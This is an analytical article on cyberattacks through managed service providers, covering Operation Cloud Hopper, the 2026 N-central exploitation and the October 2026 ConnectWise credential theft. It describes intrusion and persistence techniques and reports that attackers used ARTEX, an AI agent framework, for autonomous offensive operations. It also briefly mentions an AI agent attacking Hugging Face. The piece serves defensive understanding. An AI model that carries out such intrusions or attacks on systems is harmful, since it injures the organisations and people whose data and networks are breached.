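In Operation Cloud Hopper, spies broke into some of the world's largest managed service providers and used the providers' own accounts to enter clients' networks. They tried to avoid notice, whereas the criminals who used the same kind of access against Kaseya's customers years later, in 2021, had to reveal themselves within hours to demand ransoms. The accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems, which helped victims from late 2016, named the campaign. Its targets were mostly large companies, and some had skilled security teams of their own.

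### The attribution to China

According to PwC UK and BAE Systems' *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), the attackers were APT10 (Advanced Persistent Threat 10), a group active since at least 2009. The two firms thought it "highly likely" (a probability of 76% to 90%) that the group was based in China, partly because of the hours it kept. The attackers were active in victims' networks mainly between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. Chinese time, and they stopped registering web addresses for two hours at midday. Those hours would fit Singapore or Perth equally well, but the firms also found links to the group's older attacks, and the targets matched industries that China's government wanted to develop.

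In December 2018 American prosecutors named two suspects, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) accuses them of working for a company in Tianjin and acting in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service. The British government supported the accusation. In *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, its cyber security agency assesses with the highest level of probability that APT10 was responsible, and rates a lasting relationship between the group and the ministry one level lower, as "highly likely". China denied any involvement. Both men were still at large a year later, so no court had tested the allegations.

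### From the provider into its clients

The attackers often began with an email that tricked a provider's employee into revealing a password or opening a malicious file. They then installed malware that gave them remote control and helped them steal more passwords. They wanted the accounts that the provider's technicians used on clients' systems. PwC UK and BAE Systems found that in most cases these accounts had administrator or domain administrator rights. A domain administrator can control practically every account and computer in an organisation's Windows network.

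The attackers also needed a route from a provider's network to its clients' networks. *Special Report* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), a Reuters investigation based on 30 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents, describes how they searched providers' networks for "jump servers", the computers that connect a provider to its clients. From there they could use remote desktop, an ordinary Windows feature for operating a distant computer, to open a session on a client's machine. They signed in with the provider's real credentials, so they could take over computers without first installing malware on them.

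The attackers entered only the client networks that suited their interests. They searched the clients' systems and compressed the files they wanted into archives, which they often placed in the Recycle Bin. They then copied the archives back to the provider with Robocopy, a Microsoft tool that administrators commonly use, or sent them to an outside server with another legitimate program. Some data passed through a different client's network before it reached the attackers.

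The hackers divided the work among teams. One, which a PwC investigator called the "Tuesday team", checked that the stolen passwords still worked. Others often followed a few days later to collect data. One company found stolen files from at least five other companies on its network, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business as *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*.

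### Years inside Hewlett Packard

The best-documented provider is Hewlett Packard (HP), whose services business passed to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and in 2017 became part of the new company DXC. According to Stubbs and colleagues, HP found malicious code on a server in 2012. Outside experts then traced infections back to at least January 2010, so the intruders had gone unnoticed for at least about two years.

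HP's security staff mapped the intruders' known footholds and removed them all at once. The intruders came back, and this cycle repeated for at least five years. They copied large amounts of data before planned removals, and they repeatedly stole whole directories of credentials, which let them impersonate hundreds of employees. The Journal reports that they had also gained access to HPE's incident response team and could watch the clean-up as it happened. According to a presentation to executives in late 2016, the intruders had compromised up to 122 HPE-managed systems and another 102 that were due to move to DXC. Many of these machines served several customers.

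It is less certain that a single group was involved throughout. Western officials told Reuters that several hacking groups backed by the Chinese government took part. The Journal dates HPE's serious trouble with APT10 from early 2014 at the latest, and American prosecutors also date the campaign against providers from 2014. PwC UK and BAE Systems were almost certain only that the campaign was under way from 2016 onwards, but thought it likely that it began in 2014. APT10's campaign therefore seems to have lasted at least two years and probably four or more, and the infections of 2010 may have been an earlier part of it.

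### What they took

In the indictment, prosecutors accuse APT10 of stealing intellectual property and confidential business data through providers, but they do not say how much was taken. The indictment's figure of "hundreds of gigabytes", often cited alongside Cloud Hopper, refers to a separate campaign against technology companies and government agencies, which began around 2006 with malicious emails sent directly to the victims. The theft of personal data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel is also often cited this way, but prosecutors list it separately and do not say that it came through a provider.

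Clients often could not tell what they had lost. At the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, the intruders searched for documents containing particular strings of text. At times they seemed to want project schedules, and once they went for product manuals, some of which were already public. At Sabre, which runs reservation systems for hotels and airlines, investigators in 2015 found at least four HP machines sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Sabre said its own investigation had found no loss of traveller data and declined to comment on other data.

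Several companies said they had found no evidence of theft. These statements deserve limited weight, because an honest search could miss a theft. The attackers altered logs at Ericsson and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, usually deleted the archives from the computers they had used.

### Why detection was hard

APT10 operators signed in to clients' servers from the providers' networks, opened remote desktop sessions, ran scripts and copied files. The providers' technicians do the same things, and the operators used the technicians' accounts and some of their tools. Orin Paliwoda, an FBI agent who investigated the campaign, said at a conference that the attackers "basically look like any other traffic".

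Clients could not have blocked the tools without also blocking the provider. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Exploiting Managed Service Providers*, published by the US government in October 2018, warns that defenders often cannot block the scripts because administrators need them, and that the misuse may not be obvious in log files. The alert recommends recording normal activity so that unusual activity stands out. Defenders might then notice a technician's account signing in at three in the morning, but if the provider has staff in several time zones, the sign-in may be legitimate.

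Each client also saw only part of the stolen data's route. Its files went first to the provider's network, which it had good reason to trust, and the suspicious transfer to a foreign server could happen elsewhere. The provider could see more, but many clients' traffic passed through its systems and the attackers were using its own accounts. Tracing the whole route required combining records from the provider and several clients, and those companies had legal and commercial reasons not to share them.

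Ericsson suffered five break-ins between 2014 and 2017. In September 2016, during a response code-named "Pinot Noir", its staff could see that the intruders had entered through a connection to HPE.

Old logs might have helped, but companies often do not keep them. CISA notes that computers typically store about three days of local logs, or as much as fits in a small file. It recommends keeping central logs for at least a year, but a year of logs would not have reached back to the start of an intrusion that lasted two years.

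The attackers were not always careful. One source compared some of them to "drunken burglars" who got lost in corporate systems and seemed to grab files at random. They also put insults in their code and registered web addresses that mocked security researchers. HP knew by 2012 that it had intruders. Clients saw little of the intrusions because they were technically hard to detect, but that does not explain why providers that already knew told them so little.

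### What providers told their clients

Stubbs and colleagues found that providers withheld information from hacked clients for fear of legal liability and bad publicity. Two former HPE employees said management had only grudgingly given the company's investigators the access they needed in the Sabre case, and had cautioned against telling Sabre everything. In 2016, HPE's lawyers told staff on an investigation codenamed "White Wolf" not to share any information about it with outsiders.

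HPE did notify some clients. American Airlines said HPE had told it in 2015 that its systems "were involved in a cybersecurity incident", and Sabre publicly disclosed an incident that year on servers run by a third party it did not name. The Journal reports that HPE also gave customers the all-clear without noticing that the hackers had re-entered their networks. An incorrect all-clear can do more harm than silence, because a client that believes it stops looking for intruders. HPE said it had worked diligently to protect its customers, and strongly disputed that it had failed to cooperate fully with the authorities.

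Governments sometimes knew about a breach before the victim did, but had little power to make providers warn customers. Jeanette Manfra of the US Department of Homeland Security told Reuters, "We asked them to notify their customers. We can't force their hand."

### Documented victims and estimates

The published figures measure different things, from proven break-ins to clients that the attackers might have been able to reach.

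| Source | Providers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| PwC UK and BAE Systems, April 2017 | "multiple", unnamed | potentially thousands within reach |
| U.S. Department of Justice, December 2018 | one described, unnamed | 14 companies listed, unnamed |
| Stubbs and colleagues, June 2019 | 8 named | 7 named |
| The Wall Street Journal, in Fox Business, 2019 | at least 12 | hundreds with ties to breached providers |

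The eight providers in the Reuters investigation include HPE, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC, which was created by merging Computer Sciences Corporation with HPE's services arm, so there were fewer than eight independent companies. The Wall Street Journal adds others, including CGI of Canada and Tieto of Finland. "About a dozen" is a reasonable summary of the number of providers.

Journalists named or prosecutors listed about two dozen clients at most, and probably fewer, since the two groups may overlap. The Journal's hundreds of firms were customers of breached providers, so the attackers may have been able to reach them but did not necessarily steal data from them. The "thousands" in the 2017 report is an estimate of potential access. The true number of victims could still be well above two dozen, because Reuters could not establish how many companies the attackers had entered through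 HPE alone.

### Loud and quiet use of the same access

The Kaseya attackers lost their access within days, as providers switched off their servers and Kaseya released a patch. Encrypting a victim's files earns money only if the victim notices, and then everyone starts trying to shut the attacker out, so a criminal can usually use the access only once.

A spy gains more the longer it keeps its access to a provider. Each month brings new documents, and each new client of the provider is another possible target. The spy also has reason to avoid disrupting systems, since one crashed server could lead an investigator to the provider and end the spy's access to every client at once. A client may therefore notice no harm. Restoring from a backup cannot undo the theft, because a competitor that has read a stolen design still knows what it contains.

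Discovery does not necessarily end covert access. American prosecutors said that APT10 soon switched to new malware and new web addresses after PwC UK and BAE Systems published their findings in April 2017. In December 2018 the UK government judged that the group was almost certainly still targeting companies around the world. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal identified thousands of internet addresses still communicating with APT10's network, though these did not necessarily all belong to victims.

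Espionage and sabotage require largely the same access rights. A domain administrator who can copy every file on a server can also delete them. An undetected intruder can therefore switch from spying to sabotage later, although one who starts by encrypting files has little chance of going back to spying. The Journal reports that American officials worried about this risk, fearing that the break-ins had given China a way into critical infrastructure.

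### The same route through the cloud

Later spies, not only Chinese ones, still reach clients through service providers, but they increasingly use a provider's cloud permissions instead of its jump servers. Microsoft describes how NOBELIUM, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, stole providers' credentials and used the administrative rights that clients had delegated to those providers.

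The security company CrowdStrike documented two further cases in 2025, both involving a China-linked group it calls Murky Panda. In one, the group broke into a software-as-a-service company and almost certainly obtained its application credential. The software needed access to customers' data, so the same credential worked in every customer's tenant. The attackers signed in as the application and read customers' email, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked Murky Panda targets and moves laterally through cloud services*. CrowdStrike did not name the victim, but its description seems to fit the February 2025 breach of the backup company Commvault, according to the same article.

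In the other case, Murky Panda broke into a Microsoft cloud reseller that held delegated administrator rights over its clients. It took over a powerful administrator account and created a new user with broad privileges, SecurityBrief UK reports. The Hacker News (2025) describes an intrusion from late 2024, possibly the same one, in which the group used a supplier's access to add a temporary account to a North American client's tenant. An extra account gives the attackers another way in if the provider changes its passwords.

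As in Cloud Hopper, the attackers in these cases used legitimate access and sought information rather than ransom. CrowdStrike infers that the group chose this route to stay undetected for longer, but no measured length of stay comparable to HP's supports this. An application credential also makes intrusions harder to detect, because a program that reads thousands of mailboxes at night may be doing what the client installed it to do. APT10's operators had to open sessions on individual machines, where an alert technician might have seen them.

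## The N-central ransomware attacks of August 2026

Attackers kept breaking into remote-management tools after 2021. In 2024 they exploited flaws in ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote-access product, and many ransomware attacks on downstream clients followed, according to The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*. One of the groups involved was a criminal gang that Microsoft calls Storm-1175 and links to China. The gang has exploited more than 16 flaws since 2023, including some in SimpleHelp, another remote-management tool, according to VPN Central's *Storm-1175 exploits web-facing flaws to deploy Medusa ransomware, Microsoft warns*.

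The American company N-able sells N-central, an RMM platform, to thousands of MSPs. In August 2025, attackers used two flaws in N-central against a small number of servers that customers ran themselves, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Exploited N-able N-central Flaw to KEV After Customer Compromises* (2026). In mid-August, 1,077 N-central servers on the internet still ran outdated versions, according to HEAL Security's *1000+ Exposed N-able N-central RMM Servers Unpatched for 0-Day Vulnerabilities* (2025). A more serious flaw in N-central came to light a year later.

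### Administrator without a password

The flaw, CVE-2026-18577, let an outsider become administrator of an N-central server without credentials. N-able classifies it as an authentication bypass through an alternate path, a type of flaw in which a server checks passwords at its normal login but has another route to the same functions where the check is missing or fails.

N-able noticed the attack on Friday 31 July. Its *N-central Security Update* (2026) of 1 August traced the discovery to an unusual number of licensing errors on customers' own servers, but its *N-central Security Update* (2026) of 10 August credits Adlumin, the company's MDR service, with detecting the intruder "in real time". Both accounts may be true, but neither establishes when the attacks began. N-central servers often have no security software of their own, as Huntress' *Rapid Response* (2026) notes, so an earlier intruder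 could easily have gone unseen.

Once inside, the attackers used Take Control, N-central's remote-control feature, to open sessions on clients' machines. N-able found that they had installed Cloudflare Tunnel on some of these machines. This legitimate program opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare's network, through which someone elsewhere can reach the computer. A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic won't stop it. The attackers had set it up as a Windows service, so it restarted after every reboot. It also kept working after they lost access to the N-central server, so a provider could repair its server and still have intruders on its clients' machines.

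N-able gave the flaw a severity score of 8.2 out of 10, which is high but not critical. According to the scoring details in MITRE's *CVE-2026-18577* (2026), N-able assumed no effect on the server's integrity or availability and only minor effects on other systems. Those assumptions are hard to reconcile with an attacker's ability to run scripts on every client's computers, which Huntress called "god-mode" access. A provider that installs critical patches immediately but tests others first could have delayed installing this one.

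### What the attackers did at the clients

Sophos' *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment* (2026) describes the attack on one victim. The attackers got in at about 8 a.m. UTC on 3 August and used the N-central server to reach a backup server, application servers and domain controllers, which hold the accounts for a whole Windows network. They created an account called "veeam", the name of a common backup product, and reset the passwords of several domain administrators. They also used a program designed to disable security products, which in one instance shut down Sophos' own file scanner. They installed six other remote-management tools and renamed the Cloudflare program to look like Microsoft software. A technician cleaning up would have to find every one of these tools, since any of them could let the attackers back in.

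Huntress first saw a much quieter intrusion, in which the attackers entered one provider's self-hosted server and, through it, nine client organisations, according to The Hacker News' *N-able Says Attackers Take Over N-central Servers After Initial Fix Proves Incomplete* (2026). They connected to one machine in each organisation, listed the programs running on it and disconnected. They could use such a list to identify the security products they had to deal with, so they may have been preparing to return.

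By the afternoon of 3 August, Huntress had seen attacks on multiple organisations. It published a timeline of two of them, in which the attackers moved quickly between machines. They usually looked for domain controllers first. At least one malicious session ran under the name "MSP Support", the default for genuine Take Control sessions, so it would have looked like ordinary help from the provider to a client checking its logs.

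N-able told customers to look for a file called "svchost.exe" in users' Documents folders, but neither Huntress nor Sophos found that file in the cases they investigated. A provider that checked only for this file could have cleared a machine that the attackers still controlled. N-able later warned that a clean result from its scanning tool did not rule out a compromise.

### The link to the ransomware

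Microsoft saw Storm-1175 deploy a new ransomware program, StormEncryptor, from 2 August. The gang had previously used Medusa, and this was its first observed activity since April, according to SC Media's *Storm-1175 actor deploys new StormEncryptor ransomware after N-central vulnerability exploitation* (2026). Microsoft thinks the gang probably got in through the N-central flaw but has not confirmed it.

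The main evidence is the timing, since N-able disclosed CVE-2026-18577 on the day the encryption began. The tools also overlap. Microsoft reports that the gang used AnyDesk or SimpleHelp after breaking in, according to Help Net Security's *N-able ships second N-central hotfix as attackers keep exploiting CVE-2026-18577* (2026), and Sophos found both at its victim, but many other criminals use these programs too.

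Huntress and Sophos saw attackers break in through N-central but reported no encryption. Microsoft, which saw the encryption, did not confirm how the attackers got in. Storm-1175 could be behind all of these attacks, or several groups may have used the flaw at about the same time. According to The Record, it is unclear whether Storm-1175 carried out the attack N-able found on 31 July.

### The missing victim count

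N-able has said only that the attackers affected "a limited number of customers" and that it contacted each one. At the start of August, it had not disclosed how many client machines the attackers reached or whether they took any data.

Even a limited number of affected customers could mean many victims. If the attackers had entered the N-central servers of 20 providers with about 36 clients each, the average for providers hit through Kaseya, they could have reached about 720 organisations. They would not necessarily have harmed all of them, as Huntress' nine organisations show. Sophos found only one compromised organisation among its own customers and no evidence of widespread break-ins.

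Later publications have not provided a victim count. N-able's executives spoke to investors on 10 August, and their prepared remarks in *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) mention a recent attack by an AI agent on the AI company Hugging Face, but not the attacks on N-central. The summary of the following quarter's results in NewsBreak's *N-able Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives no count either. Both transcripts cite a base of about 500,000 businesses, but that figure covers all of N-able's products, so it can't be used to estimate how many were at risk.

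Ransomware statistics offer a rough check on the scale of the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026) reports that the security company NCC Group counted 1,073 ransomware victims worldwide in August, the highest monthly total of 2026 to that point. The article names five of the most active groups, from Qilin with 164 victims down to two groups with 43 each, but does not list StormEncryptor's operators among them. An attack on the scale of Kaseya's, which affected about 1,500 businesses, would have exceeded the month's total. An attack that large therefore seems unlikely, although the count may omit small firms that paid or recovered quietly.

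### Four hotfixes in five weeks

N-able had to correct its advice or its software again and again:

| Date in 2026 | What N-able released or advised | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | Version 2026.2, which fixed an earlier flaw, CVE-2026-18556 | A second way to exploit the same weakness |
| 1 August | Advice to upgrade to version 2026.3 | The same second way |
| 2 August | Hotfix 1 | A related attack path, found on 6 August |
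| 6 August | Hotfix 2 | Separate flaws, found in September |
| 5 September | Hotfix 3, for two of those flaws | A third, more serious flaw |
| 5–6 September | Hotfix 4 | |

The first fix, version 2026.2, failed because it blocked only one way of bypassing the login. N-able did not discover another until the morning of 2 August. In its first public notice, it had attributed the problem to versions 2026.1 and older, so a provider that followed the notice on Saturday and upgraded to 2026.3 was still exposed on Sunday.

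The problem with Hotfix 1 is less clear. N-able says Hotfix 1 closed "the original access point" and that Hotfix 2 dealt with a related path found through monitoring. Help Net Security noted that the company did not say whether attackers had bypassed Hotfix 1.

N-able said it released the first hotfix within 24 hours of discovering the impact (Alspach, 2026, *N-able N-central Flaw Sees Exploitation*). Counting from 31 July, the hotfix took about two days. Both times are far shorter than the 81 days Kaseya took to fix its login flaw in 2021, but Kaseya was responding to a private report, whereas attackers were already inside the servers of N-able's customers. N-able withheld the technical details, arguing on 10 August that they would help attackers who were still active, and promised a full explanation later.

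The September flaws were different. On 4 September, Huntress began investigating a break-in at a customer whose N-central server had every available patch. Its researchers built an attack that worked against Hotfix 2 and passed their findings to N-able, which released Hotfix 3 the next day. A separate researcher then reported a flaw, given the maximum severity score of 10, that let outsiders run their own code on the server without logging in. Huntress learned of the fourth hotfix from a post in a chat group for MSPs. It could not tell which flaw the attackers had used on its customer, because the server had already overwritten the relevant logs.

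N-able said on its incident page that attackers were exploiting this last flaw, but said in its release notes that it had no confirmation of this. On 8 September, CISA listed the flaw as exploited, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18577* (2026), so providers had good reason to believe the incident page.

### Patching against a gang that needs a day

Huntress measured how quickly N-central servers received Hotfix 1. It counted only servers that belonged to its own partners and customers and that it could reach over the internet:

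| Time on 3 August (New York) | Share without Hotfix 1 | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 12:45 a.m. | 55.6% | reachable cloud servers |
| 2:15 p.m. | almost none | reachable cloud servers |
| 2:15 p.m. | 28.6% | reachable self-hosted servers |
| 2:15 p.m. | 13.6% | all reachable servers, cloud and self-hosted |

The 55.6% and the 28.6% were measured thirteen and a half hours apart, and by the second measurement nearly all the cloud servers were safe. The Record puts both figures in one sentence, which wrongly suggests that both kinds of server were badly exposed at the same moment. The last two rows imply that roughly half of the reachable servers were self-hosted. Huntress doesn't publish the number of servers behind any of these percentages. For scale, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found nearly 1,500 N-central servers online in September, according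 to ThaiCERT's *N-able Releases Hotfix for Severe RCE Vulnerability in N-central*.

N-able says it protected its hosted servers on 2 August, which seems to conflict with the 55.6% figure. The rollout may have taken until the next morning. Some of the cloud servers may also have been rented and managed by providers themselves.

The hotfix came out on a Sunday, and 71% of self-hosted servers had it by Monday afternoon, which is quick by most standards. But Storm-1175 often goes from first entry to ransomware within a few days, and sometimes within 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026). VPN Central adds that many of the gang's attacks took five to six days. CISA listed the flaw on 3 August and gave US federal agencies until 6 August to fix it. At its fastest, the gang could have broken into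 an agency's network after the listing and encrypted it before the deadline.

The victim Sophos described lost control of its network on 3 August, a little over three hours after Huntress' first measurement. The hotfix had come out on Sunday 2 August, and if the provider's server was still unpatched, installing it that day would have kept the attackers out. The hotfix came too late for other victims, because attackers were using the flaw before N-able knew about it. For them, the useful measure is how soon somebody notices the intruder. N-able advised any customer that had installed either hotfix more than a few days late to assume that attackers might already be inside and to review every account.

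N-able published its first notice on a Saturday and its first hotfix on a Sunday, and it released the September hotfixes over the American Labor Day weekend. A small provider may have nobody at work on such days to install a hotfix, and its clients can't install it themselves because they don't run the server.

### Whether to switch the platform off

Huntress advised providers whose servers were open to the internet to consider taking N-central offline until they had installed the hotfix. It did not give this advice to every provider, because switching the console off leaves the provider without "central visibility, patching, and remote access when they may be needed most".

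Losing the console would have been a particular problem in August, because N-able's tool for finding traces of the attackers on Windows machines ran inside N-central. A provider with 50 clients could use the console to check them all at once, or switch it off and send technicians to each client with another tool. Switching it off also left any Cloudflare tunnels running. But searching for intruders through a console they might still control was risky, so it made sense to patch the server, check its accounts, and only then search the clients' machines.

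Taking the platform offline for a day is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the outage. For example, with invented figures, if a day without the platform costs $10,000 in delayed work and an attack on all clients would cost $2 million, switching off is worthwhile when the chance of an attack that day is above 0.5%. No provider could have known on 1 August whether its own chance was above that. A provider and its clients may also disagree about whether to switch off, since the provider's technicians bear much of the trouble of an outage while the clients would suffer most of the damage from ransomware.

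The disruption from switching off the platform also depends on how long it stays off. Kaseya's customers went without VSA for more than a week in 2021. A provider that switched off N-central on 1 August could have installed Hotfix 1 the next day. If it had instead followed N-able's first advice, upgraded to 2026.3 and gone back online that evening, its server would still have been vulnerable.

Providers can also restrict access to the server without shutting it down. Huntress recommends letting only known addresses or users of a private network connection reach the console. This blocks most outsiders even when the software has an unreported flaw. The restriction takes some work to set up, and if it also covers traffic from management agents, laptops in employees' homes may lose contact with the server. After the September break-in at a fully patched customer, Huntress urged providers to keep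 these limits in place even after installing the latest hotfix.

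## Stolen ConnectWise application credentials and AI attack agents, October 2026

In October 2026, attackers stole application credentials from ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managed service providers, and used them to sign in to its downstream clients' Microsoft 365 tenants. The attackers could bypass the providers because clients of many different providers had approved the same ConnectWise applications. In the N-central attacks of August, by contrast, the attackers had to break into each provider's server. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state and reports that the group used AI agents, though it is harder to tell how much difference the agents made.

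### Why a backup service needs standing access

ConnectWise Cloud Backup keeps copies of a client's email, files and Teams chats so a provider can restore them after a ransomware attack or an accidental deletion. ConnectWise acquired the product in 2024 by buying its maker, SkyKick, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Like other backup services, it needs standing permission to read and write every mailbox. If it needed each employee's approval first, it would miss anyone on holiday and could not recover the mail of someone who had left.

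After a client approves the application, an entry in the client's tenant lists what the application may do, but ConnectWise keeps the application's secret. When the application signs in to a tenant with this secret, Microsoft's servers issue a temporary pass with the permissions the client granted.

An attacker with a single secret can therefore get into thousands of tenants. Huntress warned that the stolen credential "works against every tenant the app is consented in", according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that multi-factor authentication could not stop the thief. A client can disable the application in its own tenant, but cannot change ConnectWise's secret or see that somebody has copied it.

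The permissions also went further than mail and files. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* reports that Microsoft thought the attackers had used a permission to read and change a client's directory, which holds its users, groups and applications. Copying mail does not require the right to change a directory, but managing users and licences does, and the attackers also used the applications of Cloud Management, the product ConnectWise sells for that purpose.

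### Two hours of sign-ins and nine days without backups

| Date in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–14 October | Attackers guess passwords at eight organisations, without success |
| 15 October, 06:13–08:34 | Attackers sign in to clients' tenants as the backup application |
| 16 October | ConnectWise publishes its first advisory; Huntress confirms sign-ins in 162 tenants |
| 17 October, 05:00 | ConnectWise shuts off Cloud Backup's access to tenants |
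| 17 October, about 13:00 | ConnectWise takes Cloud Management and a monitoring service, SaaS Security, offline |
| 21 October | Microsoft publishes its attribution |
| 22 October | ConnectWise announces a phased restoration |
| 25 October | ConnectWise plans to let providers restore data from 26 October |

Huntress noticed the attack because the sign-ins came from a hosting company's address, whereas the real backup service works from inside Microsoft's cloud. ConnectWise began investigating on 15 October. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* gives the times of the two shutdowns, the first of which came almost 47 hours after the main run of sign-ins began. ConnectWise reported no successful attacker activity after that in the environments it monitored.

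The shutdown also left clients without a working backup service. The company said the existing archives were encrypted and isolated and that it had found no sign of a compromise, but nobody could restore anything from them while the service was down. If the attackers had deleted a client's mail on 15 October, the client could not have recovered it from Cloud Backup that week.

ConnectWise said on 25 October that it would start restoring service the next day if tests succeeded, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Providers would first be able to restore data from existing backups. ConnectWise would re-enrol clients in the full service later, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. Even on that schedule, clients would have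 gone nine days without access to their backups, about as long as Kaseya's hosted customers went without VSA in 2021.

### Attempts, sign-ins and break-ins

The published figures count different events, and some reports have mixed them up.

| Figure | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 tenants | Attackers tried to sign in with stolen application credentials | Microsoft |
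| Almost 1,000 tenants | Sign-in activity from the attackers' address, successful or not | Huntress |
| More than 300 | Successes within that activity | Huntress |
| 162 tenants | Unauthorised sign-ins confirmed by 16 October | Huntress |
| More than 151,000 failures | Password guesses against 327 accounts at eight organisations, with no success | Microsoft |

Huntress could see only the tenants it monitors, while Microsoft runs the service that all of them use. The 2,250 tenants Microsoft counted probably include most of Huntress' 1,000, so adding the figures would count many tenants twice. Neither company has published a total for tenants the attackers entered. If the attackers' success rate of about three in ten among Huntress' customers held for all 2,250, the total would be around 700, but those customers may not be typical.

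Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises an FBI notice of 13 November as saying that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2250 downstream tenants". This wording describes attempted access as successful access. Many attempts were bound to fail because the application had no entry in the targeted tenant. Huntress saw this in a separate wave against 16 tenants in fields such as national security, trade and critical minerals, where every sign-in failed and most of the targets did not use ConnectWise.

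The security company Todyl examined intrusions in nine tenants and found only sign-ins, with no new accounts, changed passwords or added permissions, according to TecnoAndroid's *ConnectWise Cloud Backup violato*. The sign-ins do not prove that the attackers took data, but the absence of changes is weak evidence that they took none, because reading mail changes nothing in a tenant.

Reports also disagree about what a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute refers to. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft's post as giving this rate for the attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants, but also gives it as the peak rate of password guessing on 11 October. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* uses it only for the password guessing. It reports more than 200 sign-ins with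 the stolen credentials in under four minutes, or a little over 50 a minute.

The slower rate fits the other evidence much better. At 2,900 a minute, the attackers could have tried all 2,250 tenants in 47 seconds, but Huntress saw a sweep that lasted 141 minutes, with a few seconds between tenants. Spread evenly over that time, 2,250 tenants would be one every 3.8 seconds. The 2,900 figure almost certainly refers to the failed password guesses, and the sentence quoted from Microsoft's post seems to combine two separate events.

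### Access that outlasts the stolen credential

ConnectWise cancelled its own secret, but in at least one tenant the attackers had already prepared another way in. Hours before the main sweep, they used a Cloud Management application to give itself the role of global administrator, the most powerful in a tenant. Within about five minutes, they had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications that the client already trusted: a management tool for MSPs and Huntress' own security application.

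Anyone holding those credentials could have regained access after the client disabled every ConnectWise application. The logs would then have listed the intruder under the name of the client's security company. Huntress found the credential and removed it. According to ITPro, Huntress later described the same procedure in two tenants, with some differences in where the attackers had put the new secrets. Microsoft reported similar changes in multiple tenants but did not say how many.

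Huntress also saw Cloud Management applications give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 tenants. The software signature on these events matched ConnectWise's own, so they may have been the company's normal automation, and these tenants should not be counted as victims. If ConnectWise's applications do this routinely, an alert for it would go off at many clients where nothing was wrong, and administrators would soon learn to ignore the alert.

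Cleaning up took far more work than disabling the applications. ConnectWise disabled seven application identities on 17 October, according to Cybernews, which blocked new sign-ins through them everywhere. This did not undo changes already made inside tenants, and ConnectWise could not check for those changes itself because it cannot see into the tenants, iTnews reports. It asked providers to check their own tenant and every client's, including those with old, unused SkyKick connections, because a client that had stopped using the backup service years earlier could still have the application in its tenant. A provider with 50 clients had 50 client tenants to review in addition to its own.

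### Storm-0940 and ARTEX

Microsoft calls the attackers Storm-0940. The group has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). It commonly gets in by guessing passwords or exploiting internet-facing applications, then adds credentials to existing applications to keep its access. The changes in the tenants of ConnectWise's clients match that habit. ConnectWise accepted the attribution on 21 October, but it relied partly on Microsoft's intelligence, so its agreement adds little independent support.

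Early signs of the ConnectWise attack pointed to the same internet address as the password guessing of the previous days, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). Huntress had also seen someone use that address on 13 and 14 October to guess passwords at four law firms. The address links these activities but doesn't show who was behind them, because anybody can rent a server from a hosting company. The failed wave against national security and trade bodies does suggest espionage, since an ordinary criminal would have little reason to pick those 16 tenants.

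Microsoft reports that the group used ARTEX, an open-source framework of AI agents for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before criminals do. A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The user sets a goal, and the agents plan the steps, carry them out and report back. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and works with models from many companies. Shivam (2026) points out in *ARTEX explained* that conventional testing tools follow predefined commands, whereas ARTEX can choose its next step based on the results of earlier ones.

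Autumn-27 removed the original code on 8 October, a week before the sweep of ConnectWise's clients, and denied any part in the attacks. Other people had already copied the code. By late November the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), and Microsoft had seen several Chinese and North Korean state groups using the framework.

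### What the agents added

Microsoft says autonomous AI agents can work around the clock and try several routes at once, which leaves defenders little time to respond. It reports that in several cases Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in its cloud in less than three hours.

Huntress described a much more ordinary sweep, in which the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart. It thought they came from "a script working from a target list", as Tom's Hardware reports. Todyl also concluded that an automated script had made the sign-ins. Programmers have written scripts that work through a list for decades, and this job needed no judgement because the script only had to try the same secret in each tenant.

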